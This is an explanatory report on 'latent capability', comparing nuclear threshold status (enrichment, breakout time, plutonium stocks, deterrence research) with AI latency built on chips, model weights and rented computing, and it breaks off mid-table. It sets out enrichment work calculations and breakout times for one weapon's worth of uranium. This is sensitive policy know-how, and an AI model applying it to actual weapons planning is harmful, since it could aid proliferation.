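# Latent AI capability: chips, staff, rented computing and model weights as a threshold status

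## What is latent capability?

Latent capability is the means to produce a dangerous or strategic technology quickly, without having produced it. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where it is decades old. Analysts use the term "nuclear latency" for the position of countries that have no atomic bomb but have the plants, material and engineering skill to make one. A country has threshold status when it could finish a weapon soon after deciding to. A comparable condition may exist in artificial intelligence (AI), where a government or company might have the chips, trained staff or software files to match the world's strongest AI models quickly, but not yet have done so.

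*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct between 2023 and 2025, treats nuclear latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as machines. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor is near the low end. A country with large plants for making bomb material, engineers who understand the relevant explosives, and missiles that could carry a warhead is near the high end. Scholars have not agreed where on this spectrum the threshold lies, but they mostly agree that latency describes what a country could do, not what it wants. When a government deliberately builds up the option to make a bomb, this is usually called hedging, which Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran define as "latency with intent".

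### Why a civilian plant is enough

A nuclear weapon needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, in practice either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to at most 5 percent, while bomb designers want more than 90 percent.

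The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for bombs. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link many together in cascades. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist Holdren (2026) calculates that about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply a large power reactor, which needs about 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent each year. By his figures, those centrifuges could instead enrich the uranium for about 15 simple bombs a year, or about 30 of a more efficient design.

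Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside an ordinary reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant separates it out, and the owner can then use it in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

Governments have legitimate reasons to want such plants. Russia holds more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and countries are considering plants of their own as a hedge against a supply shock, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. A plant built for this reason gives a government as much latency as the same plant built with a bomb in mind.

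Japan is the standard example. It has no nuclear weapons, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors. It also decided long ago to recycle plutonium from its spent fuel, arguing that a country poor in resources should not waste usable fuel. But a reactor that was to burn the plutonium failed, and Japan now has enough plutonium to arm thousands of atomic bombs, according to AP's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) gives the official total as 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, with 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest abroad. The total did not change in 2025, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects it to fall only slightly, to about 43.7 tonnes, by the end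 of fiscal 2026.

Japan is not currently adding to this stock at home. Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan* reports that the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, due in 1997, has been delayed 27 times, and that the older plant at Tokai is closing down. Japan's latency therefore now rests more on its existing stock and its engineers' knowledge than on a working production line.

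### From material to weapon

Commentators sometimes place a country like Japan "a screwdriver's turn" from the bomb. That phrase skips most of the work.

The first step is to prepare the material, which takes more than enrichment. Enriched uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas, which technicians must turn into metal, then cast and machine into parts. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston 2026) cites a planning assumption of one to three weeks for this work.

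The second step is to build a device that makes the material explode. The simplest design, the gun type, shoots one piece of uranium into another. It needs about 50 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent, in Holdren's round numbers, and a country could trust it without a test. An implosion weapon needs roughly half as much, but the high explosive around its core must squeeze it evenly from all sides, so the charges have to go off almost exactly together. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) lists the work inspectors found Iran had done, mostly before 2004, including computer models of the implosion, explosive tests with a harmless metal in place of the uranium, special detonators, high-voltage firing equipment, and a small neutron source to start the chain reaction. Holdren says respectable estimates of the time needed to fabricate a weapon, once the material is in hand, range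 from a month to a year.

The third step is delivery. A warhead has to fit on a missile or in an aircraft and survive the trip. Choices made at the first step affect whether it can. Holdren calculates that a bomb made from uranium enriched to 60 percent could match the yield of one enriched to 93 percent if it contained about four times as much material, but would then be too heavy for a missile.

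A country can overlap these steps. Its engineers can prepare the explosives and electronics while the centrifuges run, and Lincy and Milhollin note that the engineers could do this work at laboratory scale, where outsiders would have trouble noticing it.

### Breakout time and the significant quantity

Public debate nevertheless focuses on the first step. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that "breakout" commonly means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Breakout time is how long this takes after the decision to do it.

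Part of the reason is that making the material is the hardest step for most countries. Another is that anyone can estimate breakout time from figures that inspectors publish on how many centrifuges of each type a country runs and how much uranium it holds at each grade, which isn't possible for work on detonators. According to the Congressional Research Service, breakout time served as an unclassified proxy for Iran's weapons capability during the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. The service quotes a State Department official who valued it as a way to put numbers on American negotiating goals. The deal's limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

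The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, measures "enough for one weapon" with a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the "possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (20 percent or more), and 75 kilograms if it is below 20 percent. At the end of 2024, there were more than a thousand significant quantities of plutonium in Japan.

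Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is used to set how often inspectors visit and is not, as people often assume, the least material that will make a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacture, and inspectors must come often enough that a country could not divert one significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to come about twice as often, which a short budget makes politically awkward.

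Analysts who calculate breakout times choose their own figure for how much uranium a weapon needs. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent for each weapon, of which about 16 end up in the core. They also report that some experts think a moderately skilled team could manage with 7 in the core if it accepted a smaller explosion. Two careful estimates for the same country can therefore differ by a factor of two even if they assume the same centrifuges.

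### What a partly enriched stock is worth

Most of the work of enriching uranium happens early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To bring those 1,000 atoms to 3.67 percent, the grade at which the 2015 deal capped Iran, a plant has to remove about 809 of the uranium-238 atoms. Going from there to 20 percent means removing another 156, from 20 to 60 percent another 23, and from 60 to 90 percent only 4 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and effort is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but the overall pattern holds.

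Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. To make *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, leaving *T* kilograms of waste (the "tails"), a plant must do

*P*·V(x<sub>p</sub>) + *T*·V(x<sub>t</sub>) − *F*·V(x<sub>f</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)]

and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. The feed follows from simple bookkeeping, since no uranium-235 disappears: *F*/*P* = (x<sub>p</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>)/(x<sub>f</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>).

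Holdren calculates that producing a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium takes 202 separative work units (SWU), starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 percent in the tails. Starting from 5 percent enriched uranium takes only 58 SWU, so 71 percent of the work is already done. At 60 percent enrichment, the share is 97 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, gives a share of about 90 percent for uranium enriched to 20 percent, which matches the separative work formula. At 3.67 percent enrichment, the formula gives about 64 percent, so a country that has only made ordinary reactor fuel has already done well over half the enrichment work.

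The table applies the formula to one bomb's worth of material, assumed to be 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, in a plant with a capacity of 12,000 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assign that capacity to 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges.

| Starting stock | Feed needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 5,800 kg | 5,040 SWU | none | 5 months |
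| 3.67% | about 690 kg | 1,800 SWU | 64% | 8 weeks |
| 20% | about 120 kg | 490 SWU | 90% | 15 days |
| 60% | about 39 kg | 130 SWU | 97% | 4 days |

The centrifuges are the same in every row. Breakout time depends as much on the size and grade of the uranium stock as on the machines. A country with only 100 kilograms at 3.67 percent would have to make up the difference from natural uranium and would lose most of the advantage of starting with enriched uranium.

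Published estimates show the same steep drop. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that a weapon takes about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium and 96 SWU starting from Iran's 60 percent stock. Goldston calculates that a single cascade of 175 advanced centrifuges, fed with 60 percent uranium, could produce enough for one weapon every 25 days. He estimates that 99 percent of the work is already done at 60 percent enrichment, while Holdren estimates 97 percent. Goldston assumes a target of 90 percent rather than Holdren's 93, and his totals imply that he leaves more uranium-235 in the waste, which reduces the work but uses more uranium. All these times are theoretical minimums. Centrifuges break down, and Lincy and Milhollin expect a real attempt to take longer.

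### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only enrichment. In 2015 US intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year for the remaining steps, and a State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service the same figure in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, without setting out his assumptions. If a country can enrich uranium and build the device at the same time, the slower task sets the total time, which news coverage of "one week to a bomb" tends to miss. When enrichment took a year, the two tasks took about equally long. Once it took a week, breakout time was a poor guide to when a weapon would exist, and a further fall from seven days to three would have barely changed that date.

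It can also err in the other direction. Uranium enriched to 60 percent can already be used in a bomb. According to Holdren, using the same mass of it in a design meant for 93 percent uranium cuts the yield to about a quarter, which would still devastate a city. A government willing to accept that lower yield needs no further enrichment.

The one-year figure in the 2015 deal assumed that Iran would use its known facilities, although the US government thought a secret site more likely. Such a site could be small, since 3,000 second-generation centrifuges would need about twice the floor area of an ice-hockey rink. Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has diverted material from inspected plants and rushed to build a weapon, probably because it would risk discovery and attack before it had one. The standard measure of nuclear latency therefore gives the time needed for a route that no country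 is known to have taken. It is still useful to governments that want to keep that route closed, because they need to know how quick it is, but it does not forecast what a country will do.

### How scholars count latent states

Breakout time is useful for assessing one country under close inspection. Scholars who want to compare many countries over decades need a cruder measure, and for a long time the available ones were very crude. The political scientist Sagan criticised a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". Academic indexes were hardly better. Several scored countries on general industrial indicators such as steel production, electricity supply or the number of chemical engineers. One of them gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest possible score for 2001, although none of the four could make bomb material.

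Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count enrichment and reprocessing plants, a narrower measure that is easier to verify. They began with the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to have built either kind of plant. They searched the open record for each country and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. The resulting Nuclear Latency dataset covers 1939 to 2012 and records each plant's dates, size, method and purpose, and whether its owner built it in secret. It contains 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

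That ratio is the dataset's best-known result, and it supports the view that latency and weapons are separate things. But the dataset codes 22 of the 31 countries as having built at least one plant with a military purpose, so latency without a military purpose has been less common. The threshold is also low. Forty percent of the plants are laboratory-sized, and a country with one small plant counts as latent just as a country with an industrial complex does. An earlier study that counted only non-nuclear states with large-scale fuel production found five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. The dataset also contains nothing on weapon design or missiles, and it does not estimate how long any country would need to build a weapon.

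### The AI terms

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. It contains billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called **weights**, which determine how it responds to any input. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and the model produces gibberish.

A **training run** sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and for each passage the training program compares the model's guess at the next word with the word that actually follows. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of these corrections, the model can write, translate or program. For the largest models, a run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of weights, which anyone with enough chips can copy and use.

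The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One **FLOP** (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication, and developers give this total in powers of ten. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP contains ten million billion billion operations. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.

Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the **H100-equivalent**. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and it performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A single H100 at full speed would take about 300 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The unit is rough because it ignores how much memory a chip has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring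 chips, both of which affect how well thousands of chips work together.

Running a finished model is called **inference**. Each question a user asks a chatbot requires a small amount of it, and a company with many users may need as many chips for inference as for training. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, to adapt it to a task or change how it responds. It costs a small fraction of the original training run because the developer starts from weights that already work.

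Many developers keep the file on their own servers, so customers can send questions and receive answers but never hold the model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model an **open-weight model**. Such a model may not be fully open source, because the publisher may withhold the training data and training program. The strongest models at a given date, open or closed, make up the **frontier**, which moves as developers release better ones.

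## What would threshold status mean for AI?

If training a model is enough like enriching uranium, much of the nuclear vocabulary can carry over to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two processes. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, can yield safe or harmful products, and could in principle be monitored by outsiders. Enrichment capacity largely determines a country's breakout time, so computing capacity ought to do the same for AI.

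Chips may even be easier to control than nuclear-related goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, lists goods with both civilian and military uses, each made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium, which means knowing where the chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states.

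### Chips are the centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues call their own analogy inexact and give the most important reason in a footnote. A chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, so one chip corresponds to one centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On this reading, Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to match chips with nuclear material rather than with the equipment that enriches it. A government that knows where every chip is has the equivalent of a centrifuge count, but it doesn't know what the owners have already made with the chips.

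The closest AI counterpart to fissile material is a file of model weights. Whoever holds the weights of a strong model starts with most of the computation already done, much as a country with uranium enriched to 60 percent starts with most of the enrichment done. But a country that builds a bomb uses up its uranium and has to enrich more for the next one, while weights can be copied almost for free. The IAEA's significant quantity therefore has no obvious counterpart for weights, because after the first copy, the number of available chips limits how many more can be run.

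Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to publishing model weights. Information about bomb design has spread before, but it has often not been enough, because a country still needs fissile material. Published weights let a person with moderate machine-learning skill skip training, the most expensive step.

They add that enriched uranium has a fairly narrow set of uses, so its grade is some evidence of what the owner intends, whereas a highly capable model has a very wide range of uses. They also note that chips, unlike enriched uranium, give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect at a border and rules out many of the inspectors' usual techniques.

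### Which capability, whose, and how soon

A nuclear threshold has a fixed end point because a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. A country that could build one in 1975 and still can today has kept its status. AI has no such fixed end point, so a claim of threshold status means little unless the speaker specifies a target, an actor and a length of time.

The target can be fixed, such as the ability to give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, or it can be the frontier, which keeps moving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, notes that capability at a fixed level quickly becomes cheap, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". That model is by definition behind what the state's adversaries may have.

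A country can reach the threshold for building today's best model while falling further behind the frontier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the largest training run this year takes 100 units of computation, and a country's chips could deliver 40 units in the time its government allows. Each year, better methods halve the computation needed for any given capability, and the leading developers double the size of their largest run. After about 16 months, the country can match this year's best model without buying more chips. After two years, that model takes only 25 units, but the largest new run takes 400. That is ten times what the country's chips can deliver, up from two and a half times at the start.

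Which target matters depends on the worry. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If they are right about biology, a model good enough to help an attacker this year will still be good enough in five years. Cyberattacks are less clear, since defenders can use newer models to find and repair the same flaws. A government that fears military inferiority to a rival has to watch the frontier, because only its position relative to that rival matters.

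Different actors can realistically reach different thresholds. A small group can't build a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, so its only plausible threshold is a fixed level of capability, which it would reach with weights that somebody else trained. A large AI company might be at the threshold of the frontier even if its government owns hardly any chips. Whether the government shares that status depends on whether it could make the company work for it, which is more a question of law and politics than of hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose different policies for different actors, restraining the great powers by the threat of sabotage and keeping the means of gaining advanced AI away from rogue actors, whom they consider too unpredictable to deter.

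The last part of the definition is the length of time. In nuclear policy, a "short" time has meant roughly one too short for others to respond. For AI, too, the time should be judged against the period in which a rival can still respond usefully. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible responses, from espionage through covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattack and, at the extreme, missile strikes on a data centre. An actor that needs two years to develop the capability is hardly at the threshold if its rivals could do any of this in two months.

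Threshold status measured against a moving target also expires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international institutions, points out that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because older generations go out of date within years or even months. Japan's plutonium, by contrast, will last for decades.

Air forces may be a more useful comparison here than bombs. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring national AI power the way analysts measure air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would do well against a larger second-generation one. They would count a nation's total computing power, then its models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations together. A country could have many models in total but none in the newest generation. The measures are notional,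 and Clancy and Naugle have not yet calculated them for any country.

### Time to capability

A rough model helps to keep the separate assets apart. For any route *r* to a chosen target, an actor has to assemble chips and staff (*A*), obtain weights by training or otherwise (*W*), adapt the model to the purpose (*D*) and put it into use (*P*). The actor would take the fastest route, so

*T* = min<sub>r</sub> (*A*<sub>r</sub> + *W*<sub>r</sub> + *D*<sub>r</sub> + *P*<sub>r</sub>)

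The months in this table are made up, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Route | Chips and staff | Weights | Adapting | Deploying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy new chips and train | 18 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Train on chips already owned | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Download an open-weight model | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Here the actor is four months from its target. An export control that delayed the purchase of new chips by another year would not change that, because the actor was not planning to buy them. Without the open-weight model, the actor would need 11 months. Breakout estimates that consider only chips can therefore be much too long or much too short.

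A route counts only if it reaches the target. If no published model matches the frontier, the third row no longer counts for an actor that wants a frontier model, and with the same assets that actor is now at least 11 months away. The frontier moves during those 11 months, so *T* should be defined as the first date on which the actor's best model equals the best model anyone has on that date, and there may be no such date.

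The simple sum may be too high, since steps can overlap, as when staff prepare data while builders install chips. It may also be too low, because training runs have uncertain outcomes even without sabotage, and repeating a failed run adds its months again. The first term, *A*, combines several delays. In Clancy and Naugle's diagram of national AI capacity, chips, electricity, water and skilled workers each respond to investment after a different delay, and having plenty of chips helps a country only until it runs short of the power or water to use them. The slowest input sets *A*, and it is often not chips, since *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the lead times for power and cooling in years. The diagram has no numbers, so it shows the possible bottlenecks but not which one limits a given country.

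### A European plan for AI latency

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that European governments deliberately build up AI latency, modelled on Japan's nuclear latency. Europe would keep the ability to build a "good enough" model rapidly in a crisis, without trying to match the frontier. Europe now depends on AI built by others, mostly American and Chinese developers. Full independence would take $300 billion and a decade, according to an estimate the paper cites. The economist Luis Garicano favours the opposite course of adopting foreign AI quickly and not worrying about who makes it, but that would leave Europe with no fallback if it lost access.

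They doubt that all of Europe would agree on this and suggest a coalition of willing countries. Each would have to bring some concentrated capability of its own, such as the company Mistral in France or a larger version of the AI Security Institute in Britain. The plan has five elements:

1. A permanent laboratory would distil, fine-tune and repeatedly adapt the best open-weight models. (To distil a model is to train another on its outputs.) Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme, which continues the training of models such as Llama and Qwen, is the example they want Europe to follow.
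2. The coalition would pay for shared computing and high-quality datasets on its own territory, enough for serious training.
3. It would train people for every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing and running a model.
4. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers, so that replacing a model in a public service becomes routine.
5. The members would agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis.

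The fifth element is the trigger, which Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest could be sudden export restrictions, regulatory divergence, or disruption of the online interfaces through which critical sectors use foreign models. They want an agreement like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Without one, they expect paralysis when a quick substitute is most needed. Once a trigger occurs, the members would ramp up what they have or build a full-scale general-purpose model.

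This is partly latency in the nuclear sense. Europe could build the full-scale model but has chosen not to, and the plan leaves the decision to a future crisis. But the laboratory would adapt and run working models from the start, so for many purposes Europe would already have the finished product. The proposal also gives no breakout time. It does not specify how many chips the coalition needs, how good "good enough" is, or whether "rapidly" means a month or a year, and a nuclear analyst would ask for these figures first.

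The crisis that triggers the plan could also be an export restriction on chips, in which case Europe couldn't buy the ones it lacks. It would have to manage with the clusters already on its soil, which is a good reason for the second element but also limits what the plan can deliver. Japan, by contrast, already has its plutonium. Open-weight models raise a milder version of the problem, since downloaded copies would remain usable if their publishers changed policy but would become outdated.

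Nuclear and AI latency differ most in their purpose. Other countries worry about a latent nuclear state because it might build a bomb, but a European model somewhat worse than the American ones would not alarm anyone. If the plan deters anything, it deters a cut-off, because a supplier has less to gain from withdrawing a service that it knows Europe can replace. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. The nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant built as a hedge against a supply shock. "Surge capacity", a term that Ward-Jackson and McBride also use, describes the plan better than the analogy with the bomb does.

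### What latency has gained its holders

Ward-Jackson and McBride nevertheless promise deterrence as well as resilience, and political scientists disagree about how much deterrence latency has ever produced.

The most discouraging result comes from Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They used data on which states had enrichment or reprocessing plants to test whether latency correlated with better or worse outcomes in military disputes and bargaining, and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely to be targeted in a militarised dispute, and more likely to face American sanctions.

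Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the compilers of the Nuclear Latency dataset, thinks such studies ask too simple a question. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he objects that they test whether latency works on average and don't identify the conditions under which it does. He includes his own earlier study in the criticism. The chapter separates three ways in which an unarmed state can use its latency:

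- It can threaten to build a bomb, which is a punishment if the other side dislikes proliferation.
- It can threaten to build one after an attack and then use it.
- It can leave others unsure whether it already has one. American commanders had this worry about Iraq before the ground war of 1991, although Iraq had no bomb.

All of these are weaker than a finished arsenal, and the first two work only after a delay. An attacker may expect to win, or to destroy the plants, before the defender has finished, and people tend to give less weight to harm that comes later. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union annexed Poland in little more than a month, probably less time than any state without nuclear weapons would need to build a bomb today.

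In *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical part of the book, Fuhrmann (2024) uses methods intended to separate cause from correlation to examine how fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy agreement and American troop deployments changed when a country first became latent. He also wrote twenty case studies. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) summarises his results, which he says depend on restraint. States with enrichment or reprocessing plants but no dedicated weapons programme had fewer crises, moved closer to their rivals in foreign policy, received more American troops and had adversaries who were less likely to arm. States that had the same plants and were trying to build a bomb got less reliable deterrence and faced arms races and a risk of preventive attack. He attributed Iran's difficulty to American and Israeli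 officials' belief that it was set on a weapon, writing about two months before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

This may explain much of the disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark, since an average over both kinds of state could easily come out near zero. But restraint is easy for a country that already feels safe, and the states Fuhrmann thinks best placed today, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, are all under American protection. Some of the calm that goes with restrained latency may therefore come from these alliances. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he adds a third condition to plants and reassurance, that the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable.

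Latency can also serve to extract concessions, which scholars call compellence. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state doing this must convince others both that it will pursue the bomb if refused and that it will stop if its demands are met. More capability makes the first promise more credible and the second less so. In case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, he finds that bargains are easiest at a middle level of capability, which begins around the point where a state can make its own bomb material. Japan, for example, used its refusal to limit its civil nuclear programme to press Washington for the return of Okinawa. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran and, according to the New Books Network summary, again finds that greater capacity does not bring greater advantage. Fuhrmann thinks being closer to the bomb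 is better for deterrence so long as others believe in the state's restraint. Volpe and Fuhrmann are partly answering different questions, because a state needs much more assurance that the other will stop short of the bomb to grant it concessions than to refrain from attacking it.

The finding that latency invites coercion seems the easiest to apply to AI. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to competing countries, which resembles the sanctions Mehta and Whitlark found. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls give the targeted countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts, so the controls may increase the latency they are meant to limit.

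Delay is probably a greater weakness in AI than in nuclear policy. A state that plans to train a model after an attack needs large data centres and their power supply to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues consider above-ground data centres indefensible against hypersonic missiles. A hidden copy of existing weights would survive more easily, but the state would still need chips to run it.

The threat to build seems to carry over to AI only in special cases. It depends on the other side disliking the result, and Fuhrmann says that a Japanese threat would lose force in Washington if the American government came to welcome a Japanese bomb. No treaty forbids a country from training a frontier model, and the country's allies would mostly see one as competition. If governments came to fear very advanced AI as Hendrycks and colleagues do, the threat would carry more weight, but it would also invite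 sabotage.

Restraint is even harder to apply to AI. A country can remain a latent nuclear power for decades and prove it to inspectors, as Japan does. Leading AI developers compete openly to build the strongest model, and there is no inspectorate to which a developer could show that it had stopped. Volpe's middle zone also needs a recognisable marker, and AI has no single step as hard to take, or as widely understood, as a country's first production of bomb material. The size of a computing cluster is the obvious substitute, but the relevant size changes each year as methods and the frontier advance, so a government that stopped at a given size could not be sure that its rivals would still see this as restraint a year later.

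## How quickly could owned or rented chips produce a frontier model?

Chips are the easiest AI asset to count, because the companies that make them publish their sales. At the end of 2025 the world's stock of leading AI chips was about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a very large training run needs about 100,000 of them for five months. Quite a few actors therefore own enough chips for such a run, and many more could rent them. Most of the uncertainty about how soon they would have a model comes from factors other than the run itself.

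### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, divides the stock among owners in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It estimates that five American companies with very large data centres (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The second and third rows of this table come from subtraction, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

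| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together | about 9.3 million | 46% |
| The AI developer xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave | about 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |
| World | 20.2 million | 100% |

H100-equivalents are units of computing power, not a count of physical chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) refers to "20.2 million frontier AI chips", but Epoch's total is in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be higher or lower, because one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s and some older or export-grade chips count as much less than one. The conversion compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Epoch AI considers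 it most accurate for training, which is usually limited more by raw speed than by memory.

The figures for single companies are less certain than the total. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, discloses only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the companies, then checks the result against what each company spent on buildings and equipment. The count ends in December 2025. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so today's stock is probably much larger.

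Dividing the chips among countries is harder, because Epoch records the owner's nationality and not where the chips are. American companies own at least 78 percent of the stock, but some of their data centres are in other countries. A European country may host many chips, hardly any of them owned by European companies. Both ownership and location matter for latent capability, because in an emergency a government could give orders to its own companies or take over data centres on its territory.

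China's 1.1 million is certainly too low as a measure of what Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. For rented chips, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million, which reflects how little is known. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million sold. Excluding sales to China and to companies that run no cloud service leaves about 16 million. Excluding what the leading American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle rent. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported,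 and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

Adding the owned chips, the median for smuggled ones and King's lower bound gives about 2.4 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much computing Chinese AI services consume and divides by the share of chips running at any moment, which gives about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the second figure assumes that 20 percent of the fleet is running. The same method would give about 5.6 million at 10 percent and about 1.9 million at 30 percent.

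### From chips to training time

The arithmetic of a training run is a division:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, other chips or repairs. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A reasonable working assumption is 40 percent utilisation, so each H100-equivalent contributes about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second.

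Analysts put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, and about four years on 10,000. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 500 times smaller, would take about three days on 10,000. Developers seldom publish these totals, so the largest runs of 2026 may be bigger and take proportionally longer.

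| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years |
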